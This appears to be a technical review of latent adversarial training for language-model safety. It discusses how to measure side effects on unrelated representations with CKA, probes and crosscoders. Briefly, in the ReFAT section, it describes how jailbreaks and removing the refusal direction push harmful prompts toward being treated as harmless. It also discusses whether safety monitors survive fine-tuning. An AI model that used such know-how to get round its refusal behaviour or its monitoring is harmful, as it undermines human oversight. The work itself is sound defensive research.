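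A shift that affects all prompts equally cancels out when researchers compute a direction by subtracting one average activation from another. This method is common, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it. Such a shift is among the most likely side effects of LAT, and narrow fine-tuning produced one even without an adversary. PCA also removes the shift when researchers fit the axes separately to each model, because each fit begins by subtracting that model's average.

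Comparing the models' average activations on the harmless prompts alone would solve this problem. Abbas and Petrova had already run 100 harmless Alpaca prompts through all three models, so they could have found *s_S* directly, with no further training, by subtracting the starting model's average on these prompts from the LAT model's.

Attributing the shift to the adversary would still require a matched control. The model trained on embedding perturbations comes closest, since it came from the same code and presumably the same data. Its second component stayed at 4.8%, so fine-tuning on that data probably did not produce the LAT model's large second component. But the embedding and layer 4 perturbations may differ in strength, and the experiment lacks the random perturbations that Casper and colleagues used as a control.

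Fine-tuning can also change refusal directions without an adversary. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models to refuse harmful requests, separately using ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written safety reasoning, and a form of preference training. In every model, each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those from the other methods. These models had no earlier chat training, so their refusal directions probably had further to move than Llama-2-7B-chat's did.

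### Harmless requests that look harmful

*Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing activations on harmless text before and after training. Its method, LATPC, computes the perturbation directly instead of searching for it. LATPC averages the difference between harmful and harmless activations and keeps the 30% of dimensions that vary least from pair to pair. It then subtracts a multiple of the result from the activations of harmful prompts while training the model to refuse them. The retain term is an ordinary fine-tuning loss on general text.

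Yi and colleagues plotted Llama-3-8B-Instruct's activations on harmful, harmless and pseudo-harmful prompts before and after latent adversarial training. Pseudo-harmful prompts are harmless requests that sound dangerous. Their activations clustered with those of the harmless prompts before training, but lay between the harmless and harmful clusters afterwards. Yi and colleagues think this explains why the trained model refuses more pseudo-harmful prompts.

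If so, LAT changed how the model represents some requests that it should answer normally. But pseudo-harmful prompts are the harmless requests closest to the targeted behavior, so a change in their representations is weak evidence that the representation of arithmetic, for example, changes too. The training data also included 128 pseudo-harmful prompts, meant to limit the problem. Yi and colleagues give no distances, and the plots show only relative positions. If harmless, pseudo-harmful and harmful prompts start at 0, 1 and 10 along some axis, and only the harmless group moves, to −5, then the pseudo-harmful group goes from a tenth of the way toward the harmful group to two fifths of the way without moving.

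Yi and colleagues found that harmful and harmless prompts were still largely mixed together in the shallower layers after training. They placed adapters only in layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 of this model, so activations before layer 8 must be identical to the starting model's on every input. This guarantee is stronger than any retain term offers, but it covers only the layers before the first adapter.

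Yi and colleagues also tested a correction applied while the model is in use. A linear classifier at each layer learns to distinguish pseudo-harmful from harmless prompts, and when it detects a pseudo-harmful prompt, the correction moves the activation toward the harmless side. The classifiers were nearly 90% accurate, but without comparable figures for the starting models, this doesn't show whether adversarial training made the two groups easier to tell apart. The correction reduced refusals of pseudo-harmful prompts in all three models where they tested its effect, so the position of these activations affects the model's answers. This doesn't prove that the shift during adversarial training caused the extra refusals, because the same correction might reduce refusals in the starting model too.

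Safety training without a latent adversary may have a similar effect. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, plotted activations after four such methods: ordinary fine-tuning, DPO, gradient ascent and circuit breakers. After each one, activations for some harmless but sensitive questions, such as one about how methamphetamine harms the body, were mixed in with those for harmful questions. The plots show only the trained models, so some of the mixing may predate the training. They are still a reason not to treat the shift under LATPC as specific to LAT.

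The LATPC plots also seem to conflict with those of Abbas and Petrova. LATPC made harmful and harmless prompts easier to separate in Llama 3, whereas Abbas and Petrova's training appeared to make them harder to separate in Llama 2. The different adversaries could explain this. LATPC's adversary removes part of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, so training favors strengthening whatever difference remains. Abbas and Petrova's adversary is untargeted and can disturb any part of the representation at layer 4. The models, layers and retain data also differ, so no single factor is clearly the cause.

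### Refusal-feature adversarial training

Yu and colleagues developed ReFAT, the method LATPC builds on. During training, ReFAT removes the whole refusal direction from the activations of harmful prompts about half the time, and the model learns to refuse anyway. The many activation plots in their paper, which cover Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma models, all show the models before ReFAT. In these plots, jailbreaks move harmful prompts toward the harmless cluster, which is why ReFAT trains against this shift. Yu and colleagues evaluated the trained models with benchmarks, attacks and sample answers.

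One of their experiments shows how much unrelated text depends on the refusal direction. They fixed the direction at its average value for harmful prompts and tested the starting models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The three models' scores fell by 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points. The models therefore keep most of the knowledge that MMLU tests when the refusal direction carries no information about the prompt, as long as its value stays within the usual range. A LAT run that changed only this direction, and kept it in that range, would probably remove little general knowledge.

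In ReFAT, Yu and colleagues recompute the refusal direction every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts, because activations keep changing during fine-tuning. This requires computing the average activation on harmless prompts at each layer. Saving these averages, ideally for a fixed set of prompts, would provide the missing measurement of how far the representation of harmless text drifts during a run and at which layers.

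### The comparison that is missing

As of December 2026, searches of research preprints found no layer-by-layer comparison of activations on text unrelated to the targeted behavior, even for the LAT models that Sheshadri and colleagues released. Yu and colleagues measured only the robustness and benchmark scores of the released LAT version of Llama-3-8B.

Newer work on LAT has the same gap. Merzouk and colleagues found that training a model to disagree with statements of bad character traits preserved general ability better than training it to agree with good ones. They suggest that disagreement training suppresses one narrow direction, while agreement training constrains many directions and competes with directions the model needs for other tasks. They stress that this is an interpretation. They propose comparing the direction that disagreement training produces with the refusal direction,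 which would test their explanation of disagreement training but not whether agreement training competes with other tasks.

A researcher would run the same arithmetic problems, French sentences and encyclopedia articles through a model before and after latent adversarial training, save the activations at every layer, and subtract them token by token. The average difference would reveal any shift common to all the text, and the variation around that average would show whether some subjects changed more than others. The researcher could also use a similarity score such as centered kernel alignment (CKA) to check whether the activations still arrange the same inputs in the same way.

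*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts the crosscoder, one of the tools for finer comparison, to narrow fine-tuning. A crosscoder takes matched activations from a model and its fine-tuned version and learns a single dictionary of features, which are directions that often correspond to recognizable concepts. Each feature has a separate copy of its direction for each model, and comparing the two copies gives the feature a score. A score near 0.5 means both models share the feature, and a score near 1 means it is specific to the original. If LAT had erased a feature used in French grammar, that feature should score near 1, provided the crosscoder had learned it from French text.

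## Similarity scores and what they show for related kinds of training

Researchers usually compare two models layer by layer with centered kernel alignment (CKA) or cosine similarity, which reduce thousands of activations to a few numbers per layer. They have used these scores on several kinds of training that resemble LAT in some respect, such as training image classifiers against an adversary or making a language model forget a set of documents. The results give a rough idea of how much LAT might change unrelated representations.

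### How linear CKA works

To calculate linear CKA at one layer, a researcher runs the same *n* inputs through both models and records one activation vector per input. The first model's vectors form the rows of a matrix *X*, and the second model's form the rows of *Y*. After subtracting each column's average, the researcher calculates

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

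The Frobenius norm, marked *F*, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

CKA can also be calculated as the cosine similarity between two tables, each treated as a long list of numbers. The first table, *XX*ᵀ, contains the dot products between the first model's activations for every pair of inputs, so it shows which inputs that model represents similarly. The second, *YY*ᵀ, is the same table for the second model. Because CKA depends only on how the inputs relate to one another, the score stays at 1 if training only rotates all the activations together, multiplies them all by the same factor, or adds the same vector to all of them.

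Cosine similarity compares the directions of the two models' vectors for a single input. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular, so a rotation can reduce it to 0. A large component that all inputs share can also keep it misleadingly high. Suppose an input's activation changes from (10, 1, 0) to (10, 0, 1), and every input has the same 10 in the first position. The part that distinguishes this input from others has rotated 90 degrees, but the cosine is still 0.99. Centered cosine similarity avoids this problem by first subtracting the average over all inputs.

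*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) uses centered cosine and CKA together. If the cosine is low and CKA is near 1, training has probably done little more than rotate the activations. If both are low, training has changed how the activations for different inputs are arranged relative to one another.

CKA stays at 1 when training shifts all activations by the same vector or scales them all by the same factor. This is a drawback for studying LAT, because narrow fine-tuning tends to add a common offset to activations on all text, and LAT's objective favors longer activations. A study of LAT should therefore report the average shift and the change in length separately.

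### Why a high score can hide a loss

CKA also gives far more weight to directions in which activations vary a lot. Suppose activations vary along only two uncorrelated directions, with a variance of 100 along the first and 1 along the second. The second direction carries a concept, such as whether a sum involves a carry. If training erases that direction completely and leaves the first alone, the score is

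$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{100^2}{\sqrt{100^2+1^2}\times 100}\approx 0.99995$$

The CKA formula squares the variances, so a direction with a hundredth of another's variance has a ten-thousandth of its weight. Erasing the higher-variance direction instead would reduce CKA to 0.01.

Real activations are uneven too, which is why Ashkboos and colleagues could delete many directions from a language model with little loss in performance. *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities* (Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2021 finding by Ding and colleagues that CKA may change very little when components that correlate strongly with a model's accuracy are deleted. Cianfarani and colleagues did not consider this a problem for their own study, which looked for large differences between training methods. It is a bigger problem for studying LAT, because the loss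 of a single minor concept would count as a collateral change.

A low score can also be misleading. If training shrinks the first direction's variance from 100 to 1 and leaves the second alone, CKA falls to 0.71. No information is lost, because multiplying the first direction by 10 would restore the original activations, and a retrained linear probe could still read both directions.

Having few inputs relative to the number of dimensions also inflates the score. Two unrelated sets of random activations with *d* dimensions and *n* inputs score about *d*/(*d* + *n*), which is 0.87 for 2,048 dimensions and 300 prompts. The inflation should be smaller for real activations, which concentrate in fewer directions. Cianfarani and colleagues used a version of CKA that corrects for this inflation.

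### Image classifiers trained against an adversary

The most direct evidence about an adversary's effect comes from image classifiers. Cianfarani and colleagues trained some networks normally and others on images that an adversary had altered, with the same set-up otherwise. The adversary used ten rounds of PGD, the search method that LAT also uses. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network classified 87.6% of clean test images correctly, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary network. On altered images, it classified 44.2% correctly, compared with 0% for the ordinary network.

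Cianfarani and colleagues then ran clean images through the ordinary and adversarially trained networks and calculated CKA for every pair of layers. The similarity between the two networks was very low on CIFAR-10 and on two subsets of ImageNet. Layers in an ordinary network form blocks, with high similarity inside a block and low similarity outside it. In the adversarially trained networks, these blocks almost disappeared, and even distant layers resembled each other. This effect grew with the size of the perturbations allowed during training. They suggest that a harder task uses more of a network's capacity and leaves its layers less specialized.

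Two networks from separate training runs may differ even without an adversary. This variation between runs probably does not explain most of the gap, because networks trained against different but related types of perturbation ended up with similar representations.

Training against an adversary can therefore change how a network represents clean inputs, but the size of the effect probably does not carry over to LAT. These networks learned their representations during adversarial training, whereas LAT briefly fine-tunes a model that is already trained. The clean images also came from the classification task the adversary attacked, whereas a question about French grammar has little to do with refusing harmful requests. The link between perturbation size and representation change is easier to apply to LAT. Researchers could train LAT models with several perturbation radii ε and check whether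 changes on unrelated text grow with ε.

### Noisy training data and variation between runs

Comparing a LAT model with a matched control would require knowing how much two runs of the same training differ by chance. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* measured this for ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B to classify the sentiment of reviews, answer questions about a passage, and translate English into French. They trained one version on clean data, which serves as a matched control, and others on data with errors in 20%, 30% or 40% of examples. The errors were wrong answers, typos or grammatical mistakes.

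Clean models trained with different random seeds had CKA scores of at least 0.890 with each other. The corresponding scores between clean and noisy models were 0.11 to 0.42, so chance variation cannot account for the difference. Early layers usually changed least and later layers most.

Training on wrong answers changed representations the most in every task. Training with typing mistakes is more like LAT, because it disturbs the input but keeps the answers correct, while LAT disturbs the model's internal computation and also keeps the answers correct. The researchers put typing mistakes in about 10% of the words in each affected example, which had little effect on most accuracy scores. Llama 2 classified 94.1% to 94.4% of reviews correctly after training with typing mistakes in 30% or 40% of its examples, compared with 94.1% after clean training. LAT could have a larger effect because its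 adversary searches for the most disruptive perturbation it can find, while typing mistakes are random.

The two larger models were trained with low-rank adapters, as many LAT models are, but the adapters did not prevent large changes. The researchers measured similarity on test examples from the same task as the training data, so their results do not show how far the changes spread, for instance whether training on noisy reviews altered the representation of French.

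The experiment also shows why both the treated models and the controls need several seeds. With 40% of its training labels wrong, Llama 2 scored 95.7% on sentiment with one seed, 83.5% with another and 27.2% with a third. The clean models with these seeds all scored about 94%. Someone who ran the noisy training only once could have concluded that it was harmless or disastrous. If LAT is similarly unstable, researchers would learn little about it by comparing one LAT model with one control.

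### Drift on harmful and harmless prompts

Similarity scores on harmless prompts are available at every layer for adapter training with no adversary and no safety data. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 chat models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using rank-16 adapters on all the linear layers. They trained on 10,000 worked solutions to problems in mathematics, code and general reasoning. The data contained nothing harmful, but the share of harmful requests the models complied with rose from 10.0% to 20.3% for the smaller model and from 13.3% to 25.3% for the larger.

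To find the layers responsible, Zhu and colleagues compared each trained model with its starting model on 300 harmful prompts and on 300 harmless ones from Alpaca. They used the activations at the last token of the prompt and divided the drift on harmful prompts by the drift on harmless ones:

$$r=\frac{1-\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{harmful}}}{1-\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{harmless}}}$$

A ratio above 1 means that representations of harmful prompts changed more. These are the results for some of the layers, numbered from 0:

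| Model and layer | CKA on harmful prompts | CKA on harmless prompts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, layer 6 | 0.976 | 0.989 | 2.21 |
| 3B, layer 15 | 0.944 | 0.934 | 0.85 |
| 3B, layer 23 | 0.819 | 0.920 | 2.27 |
| 3B, layer 35 (last) | 0.459 | 0.472 | 1.02 |
| 7B, layer 9 | 0.921 | 0.941 | 1.32 |
| 7B, layer 17 | 0.780 | 0.853 | 1.50 |
| 7B, layer 24 | 0.737 | 0.623 | 0.70 |
| 7B, layer 27 (last) | 0.674 | 0.576 | 0.77 |

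The ratio peaks at 2.27 in the smaller model and 1.50 in the larger one. Zhu and colleagues interpret the layers around each peak as those that determine whether the model refuses.

The scores for harmless prompts are more useful than the ratio for finding collateral change, because the ratio does not depend on how large the two drifts are. At layer 6 of the smaller model the ratio is 2.21, but the representations of both sets of prompts had hardly moved, and Zhu and colleagues treat the value as noise. At the last layer it is close to 1, even though the representations of harmless prompts had drifted further than at any other layer. A LAT model could have a high ratio, which would suggest a well-targeted change, even if its representations of harmless text had changed considerably.

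Those scores show that representations can change even when training uses adapters and harmless data. After at most a few hundred weight updates, CKA on ordinary instructions fell to 0.472 and 0.576 at the last layer. The actual change may be larger, because the formula tends to overstate similarity with only 300 prompts.

Part of the late-layer drift probably comes from a new reply format. The training data taught the models to start their replies with a long, marked section of reasoning. Neither model did this before training, but afterwards 46% of one model's replies to the harmful prompts and 60% of the other's included such a section. The model predicts the start of its reply from the activations at the last prompt token, so those activations would have to change. LAT is less likely to cause this kind of drift on harmless prompts, because its retain data usually consists of ordinary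 chat replies.

The results come from one seed per model. Zhu and colleagues also tried a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, two models from other families and a different set of mathematics problems. Safety did not get worse while reasoning was maintained in any of these cases, so they analyzed layers only in the two models that showed this pattern. The peaks in the ratio may not be typical of fine-tuning in general.

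Penalizing movement at a few layers does not always limit it in later layers. Zhu and colleagues added a penalty for moving along the direction that separates refusing from complying. In the larger model, penalizing layers 15 to 19 also removed nearly all the movement in the next five layers, where the average went from −15.9 to −0.1. In the smaller model, penalizing layers 20 to 26 left the average movement in the later layers at −3.0, about the same as the −2.8 without a penalty. When they penalized only layers 20 and 21, movement in the next five layers became 2.8 times as large. RMU and circuit breakers penalize movement in every direction, so their retain terms may be harder to get around. But stable activations at the penalized layers do not show that other layers stayed the same, unless the weights in between are frozen.

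### Retained text after unlearning

Unlearning studies are closer to some uses of LAT, since Sheshadri and colleagues added LAT to existing unlearning methods such as gradient ascent and RMU. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) examined both methods without an adversary, mostly on the language model Yi-6B. The models were trained to forget paper abstracts and computer code.

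After a single round of gradient ascent, CKA with the original model was close to 1 at every layer. These scores are for the text to be forgotten, whose representations were the most likely to change, so representations of unrelated text seem unlikely to have changed much. But the changes may have been in low-variance directions, where they would hardly affect CKA.

Xu and colleagues also had the model process 100 unlearning requests in succession. At high learning rates, gradient ascent brought CKA close to zero in most layers, and further training on the forgotten text did not restore it. At lower learning rates, the model lost much of its ability on both forgotten and retained text but recovered after further training. In those cases, Xu and colleagues found that activations on forgotten, retained, and unrelated text all drifted in similar ways. This is the closest that the results for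 related kinds of training come to measuring collateral change from a method that LAT builds on.

They also measured the mean PCA distance. At each layer, they took the two directions along which the original model's activations vary most, measured how far the average activation had moved in the plane of those directions, and averaged the distances over the layers. Unlike CKA, this distance changes when all the activations shift by the same vector, provided the shift lies partly in the plane.

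| Method and learning rate | Accuracy on forgotten text | Distance on forgotten text | Distance on retained text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 16.8% | 9.6 | 6.9 |
| RMU, 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 22.1% | 10.7 | 3.8 |

The original model's accuracy on the forgotten text was 78.9%, so the two methods produced a similar amount of forgetting in these runs. Representations of the forgotten text also moved about equally far under both methods, but those of the retained text moved only about half as far under RMU as under gradient ascent. This is expected because RMU penalizes changes to benign activations, while this version of gradient ascent had no retain term. However, the distance on retained text under gradient ascent had a standard deviation of 4.1 across four seeds, which is more than the difference between the methods, so the comparison is only weak evidence that activation-based retain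 terms limit changes to retained text.

It is also a more severe test than most LAT runs, which have one target and include retain data. Image experiments in *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (Kim, Cha and Kim, 2025) suggest that retain data matters. Kim and colleagues used a range of methods to make a classifier forget 100 of its 1,000 classes, then compared its representations with those of the original network and of a network retrained from scratch without those classes. Most methods left the representations close to the original. Three others, including gradient ascent, produced representations very different from those of both networks, and all three train only on the images to be forgotten.

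The retrained network is a useful reference because removing 100 classes should change some representations. A large difference from the original network is therefore not necessarily damage. Retraining a language model from scratch is usually too expensive, so a study of LAT would have to rely on text far enough from the target behavior that its representations should not change.

### Circuit breakers

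Circuit-breaker training uses the same safety data as LAT and often, like LAT, uses adapters, but it has no adversary. Zou and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct, before and after this training, on a harmful reply whose opening words they had supplied. At layer 10, the cosine similarity between the two versions' activations began to change dramatically while the model was still processing those opening words, but it did not change substantially at layer 5.

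The training loss applied at layers 10 and 20, and the adapters covered layers 0 to 20. Training could therefore change the layers before layer 10, but activations at layer 5 stayed much the same on this prompt. LAT might behave differently, because it can reduce its loss by making earlier layers produce activations with larger norms.

Zou and colleagues found, however, that the activations often became much longer once the circuit breakers took effect, although the loss on harmful text depends only on direction. This is evidence that safety training can change the length of activations even when no loss term rewards the change. It does not show that the same happens on ordinary text, where the retain term penalizes such changes.

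The prompts that Zou and colleagues describe in this analysis all set off the circuit breakers, so the cosine similarities concern the targeted behavior. Training already computes the distance between the two models' activations on the retain data, so measuring it on other benign text would take little extra work. Researchers could make the same measurement for the hybrid of circuit breakers and LAT that O'Brien and colleagues trained.

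### A comparison that could settle the question

A study of LAT could train copies of one chat model with a latent adversary, with random perturbations, and with no perturbations (the matched controls), using several seeds for each.

The researchers would then compare the residual stream after every layer on a fixed collection of texts. The collection would include arithmetic, French prose, computer code and encyclopedia articles. It could also include everyday chat that resembles the retain data and harmless medical questions that resemble the harmful prompts. If the changes were large for the medical questions and smaller for texts less like the harmful prompts, that would suggest they spread through shared processing. Equally large changes in every domain would suggest a more general disturbance.

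Each domain needs its own CKA score. In a pooled sample, the difference between French and computer code would probably account for much of the variance. CKA could then stay near 1 even if the model no longer distinguished one French sentence from another, for the same reason that erasing the low-variance direction left it at 0.99995. Calculating CKA a second time without the few strongest directions would help detect changes in weaker directions within each domain. The sample should also contain many more tokens than the activations have dimensions.

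The variation between seeds would show which differences are large enough to matter. Suppose a study has three LAT models and three matched controls, and the adversary makes no difference. At any given layer and in any given domain, there would still be a 1 in 20 chance that all three LAT models are further from the starting model than all three controls. With 32 layers and six domains, there are 192 comparisons, so about ten would show this pattern. With five models in each group, the chance falls to 1 in 252, and fewer than one such result would be expected in the whole study.

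If the LAT models and the matched controls drifted equally, the training data would be the likely cause. If the LAT models drifted further than the controls, the next step would be to compare them with controls whose weights had moved as far as theirs. Repeating the experiment with several perturbation radii would show whether a stronger adversary causes more drift.

This would answer the question for the geometry of the representations. High similarity in all the groups would rule out a large rearrangement, but a concept in a low-variance direction could still have disappeared. Checking for that requires a probe for the concept.

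## Probing for unrelated concepts before and after training

A probe can detect the loss of a concept even when that loss barely affects CKA, because the probe depends only on the directions that carry the concept, including those along which activations vary little. But researchers would need to choose the concepts in advance and then run two different tests on each.

### Frozen and retrained probes

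In the frozen test, researchers train a probe on the starting model and apply it unchanged to the LAT model to see whether the model still encodes the concept in the same way. In the retrained test, they fit a new probe to the LAT model's activations to see whether a linear probe can still detect the concept at all.

A linear probe multiplies an activation *x* by a list of weights *w* and adds a constant:

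$$s = w\cdot x + b$$

If the score *s* is above zero, the probe classifies the concept as present. When training moves an activation by Δ, the frozen probe's score changes by *w*·Δ, so movement perpendicular to *w* does not change the score.

Researchers often report a probe's AUROC, the chance that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose French sentences score 1 and English ones −1, and LAT raises every score by 5. The scores are now 6 and 4, so the AUROC is still 1. But both scores are positive, so the probe labels every sentence French and its accuracy falls to 50%. High AUROC with low accuracy is therefore a sign of a shared offset, which CKA ignores.

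The two tests have four possible combinations of results:

| Frozen probe | Retrained probe | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | The model still encodes the concept in much the same way |
| Fails | Passes | The concept is still readable, but its encoding has moved |
| Fails | Fails | A linear probe can no longer read the concept at this layer and token |
| Passes | Fails | Something went wrong with the retraining |

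If both probes fail, the model may still represent the concept in a place or form that the probe misses, like the carry in the earlier example. If only the retrained probe fails, the usual cause is too little training data, since the frozen probe's weights still work and retraining could have found them. With 4,096 dimensions and a few hundred examples, a linear probe can fit any labels perfectly, even random ones, and then do badly on new examples.

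A probe trained before fine-tuning can still work afterward, even if the direction that separates its two classes has rotated. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained harm probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a distilled model fine-tuned on 800,000 samples curated with a stronger reasoning model. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35°. On XSTest, a set of prompts in which safe and unsafe requests use the same alarming words, the probes' AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

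Geometry explains part of this. If the two classes form equal round clouds, a probe whose direction is off by an angle θ still captures a fraction cos θ of the separation between them. At 30° that fraction is 87%, enough to lower an AUROC of 0.93 only to 0.90. The probes did better than this on the distilled models, probably because some of the rotation was in directions that did not affect their scores.

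Tsatsos also tracked 38 directions unrelated to safety, such as one for whether a prompt began with "How". Distillation generally rotated these directions about as much as the safety direction, and in every model family it rotated the one for prompt length more than the safety direction. Fine-tuning can therefore rotate directions that have little to do with its purpose. But distillation is much heavier training than a typical LAT run, and Tsatsos did not test whether probes for these other properties still worked.

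### Harm probes after harmful fine-tuning

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, applied frozen probes after training with the opposite aim to LAT. They fine-tuned six chat models on up to 100 harmful examples, using rank-16 adapters, and at 100 examples the models had almost stopped refusing. The probes, trained before this fine-tuning, could still rank harmful prompts above benign ones. Their AUROC was 0.892 to 0.997 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 0.750 to 0.995 across all six models after 100 examples.

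The probes' original thresholds worked much less well. Accuracy was 60% or lower in 49 of 72 tests on the six models, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy fell most where the average score had shifted most, a change that AUROC alone would not show.

The high AUROC figures also overstate how much information the probes were extracting from the models' representations, because Lee and colleagues tested the probes on the same prompts they had trained them on. On new prompts, the AUROC for Llama ranged from 0.824 to 0.942, while a classifier that used only the words scored 0.813. Three base models without safety training separated the original prompts almost as well (0.907 to 0.944) as their chat versions (0.946 to 0.976). Most of this ability seems to come from pretraining rather than safety training.

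This is mildly encouraging for LAT, because a distinction learned in pretraining survived fine-tuning that did little to reward it. But harm is an unusually easy concept to preserve. Many words and topics hint at it, so a model can lose some of these cues and still separate the prompts. There are far fewer cues for whether a sum involves a carry. LAT against jailbreaks also rewards a model for distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, but its loss on harmful prompts doesn't reward representing carries. So if a LAT model passed a harm probe, that would be weak evidence that it had kept unrelated concepts.

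### Concepts other than harm

Searches turned up no study that has probed a LAT model for truth, sentiment, language, syntax or number. The closest precedent is *How Does Adversarial Fine-Tuning Benefit BERT?* (Ebrahimi, Yang and Zhang, 2021), which concerns BERT, an early Google language model. It fine-tuned BERT to classify texts, both normally and with an adversary that used 20 rounds of PGD to perturb the token embeddings. The normally trained version is a matched control.

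They then trained new linear probes on each version's last layer to recover sentence structure, meaning which word each word depends on. The probe scored 79.3 on the original BERT. After fine-tuning, it scored:

| Fine-tuning task | Without adversary | With adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia topics | 74.9 | 76.4 |
| Subjective or objective | 72.7 | 74.8 |
| News topics | 69.7 | 74.0 |
| Film reviews | 66.6 | 74.2 |

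All the fine-tuned models lost some syntactic information, but those trained with an adversary lost less. This is evidence that an adversary doesn't necessarily increase collateral change. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning let a few words, such as those expressing sentiment, dominate the representation of a sentence. The adversary moderated this effect, so the representation retained more of the sentence's structure.

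Something similar could happen in LAT if ordinary refusal training teaches a model to react to a few alarming words. But the BERT result may overstate the adversary's benefit. Ebrahimi and colleagues chose the perturbation size using results from a related grammar test, and they trained each model only once. Their training had no retain data, which might have preserved syntax without an adversary. LAT also usually perturbs layers deeper than the embeddings.

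Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, compared frozen and retrained probes on a concept unrelated to harm. Their prompts assigned tasks to several names, added distracting text, and then asked for one name's task. During reinforcement learning on code, a frozen probe's accuracy at identifying the correct task fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the accuracy of a probe retrained at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. Some of the frozen probe's drop therefore came from a change in encoding, but the concept also seems to have become somewhat harder to decode. The size of this second effect is uncertain, because a retrained probe showed no clear trend in another of their measurements on code training.

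Fine-tuning can also make a concept easier for a probe to detect. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's study of another model, OLMo-2-7B, probe accuracy on the same kind of task rose from 0.787 in the base version to 0.953 after supervised fine-tuning. A comparison of LAT models should count such gains, as well as losses, as collateral changes.

How well a frozen probe transfers can depend on the concept. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reports that probes trained on base models still worked on many attributes after instruction tuning. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), researchers moved probes between two separately trained models. Most worked reasonably well, but those for programming code and human language worked only after retraining. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) finds that safety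 probes often stop working after adapter training, usually because the encoding has drifted rather than because the information is gone. LAT therefore seems more likely to cause drift than erasure, although none of these models had been trained against a latent adversary.

### Adapter fingerprints

A probe can also succeed by detecting which model produced an activation. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, trained a pair of low-rank adapters for each of five models, one on correct answers and the other on plausible but wrong ones. Probes separated the "honest" activations from the "dishonest" ones almost perfectly, and in four of the models they did so within the first three layers.

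But every honest activation came from one adapter and every dishonest activation from the other. As a control, Zolfaghari trained two more adapters on random data unrelated to honesty. Probes could also tell these two apart, with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 from layer 1 onward. Adapter training had left a "fingerprint" that the probe could detect regardless of what the data was about.

A high AUROC shows that the difference between two models is consistent, but that difference may be small or unimportant. For example, if one adapter adds 0.01 along a direction in which activations normally vary by only 0.001, a probe will separate the two models perfectly even though no concept has changed.

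Zolfaghari found little overlap between the fingerprint and honesty directions. Their average cosine similarity in Llama-3.1-8B was only 0.038, though that is about three times the value expected for two random directions. Removing the fingerprint also made the honesty probes somewhat less confident, so the two signals were not fully separate.

The problem applies to LAT. Assogba and colleagues, for example, trained rank-64 adapters on both the attention and feed-forward matrices. A probe trained to distinguish their LAT model from its starting model would probably succeed whether or not the adversary had changed anything of interest. All of a concept probe's training examples, with and without the concept, should therefore come from a single model. The fingerprint is then present in both classes, so the probe can't use it to tell them apart. The fingerprint can still shift a frozen probe's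 scores, which is another reason to report AUROC and accuracy separately.

### Crosscoders

Probes can test only concepts that someone has thought to label. A crosscoder could find others, because it learns its features without labels. It approximates each model's activation as a sum of features:

$$\tilde h^{\text{start}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{start}}+b^{\text{start}}\qquad\quad \tilde h^{\text{LAT}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{LAT}}+b^{\text{LAT}}$$

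The number *f_j* is the strength of feature *j* on a given piece of text, and it is the same for both models. The direction *d_j* differs between the models, and if the LAT model's direction has a length near zero, LAT appears to have erased the feature. The constants *b* can absorb an offset common to all text, so researchers should compare them as well as the features.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the original training method can make shared features look exclusive to one model. That method uses an L1 penalty, which charges for the length of each direction so that the crosscoder explains each activation with few features. Suppose a feature has length 10 in the starting model and 1 in the LAT model, and the penalty is 2 per unit of length. With *f_j* fixed at 1, the crosscoder minimizes

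$$(10-\ell_{\text{start}})^2+2\,\ell_{\text{start}}+(1-\ell_{\text{LAT}})^2+2\,\ell_{\text{LAT}}$$

The best lengths are 9 before LAT and 0 after, so the feature looks erased even though LAT has only weakened it. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. They also describe latent decoupling, in which both models have a concept but the crosscoder represents it with one feature in one model and a different combination of features in the other.

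Minder and colleagues detect these errors by measuring how well a supposedly exclusive feature explains the other model's activations. When they compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 features an L1 crosscoder had marked as exclusive to the chat model failed this check. A variant called BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch instead of penalizing length, largely avoided both errors.

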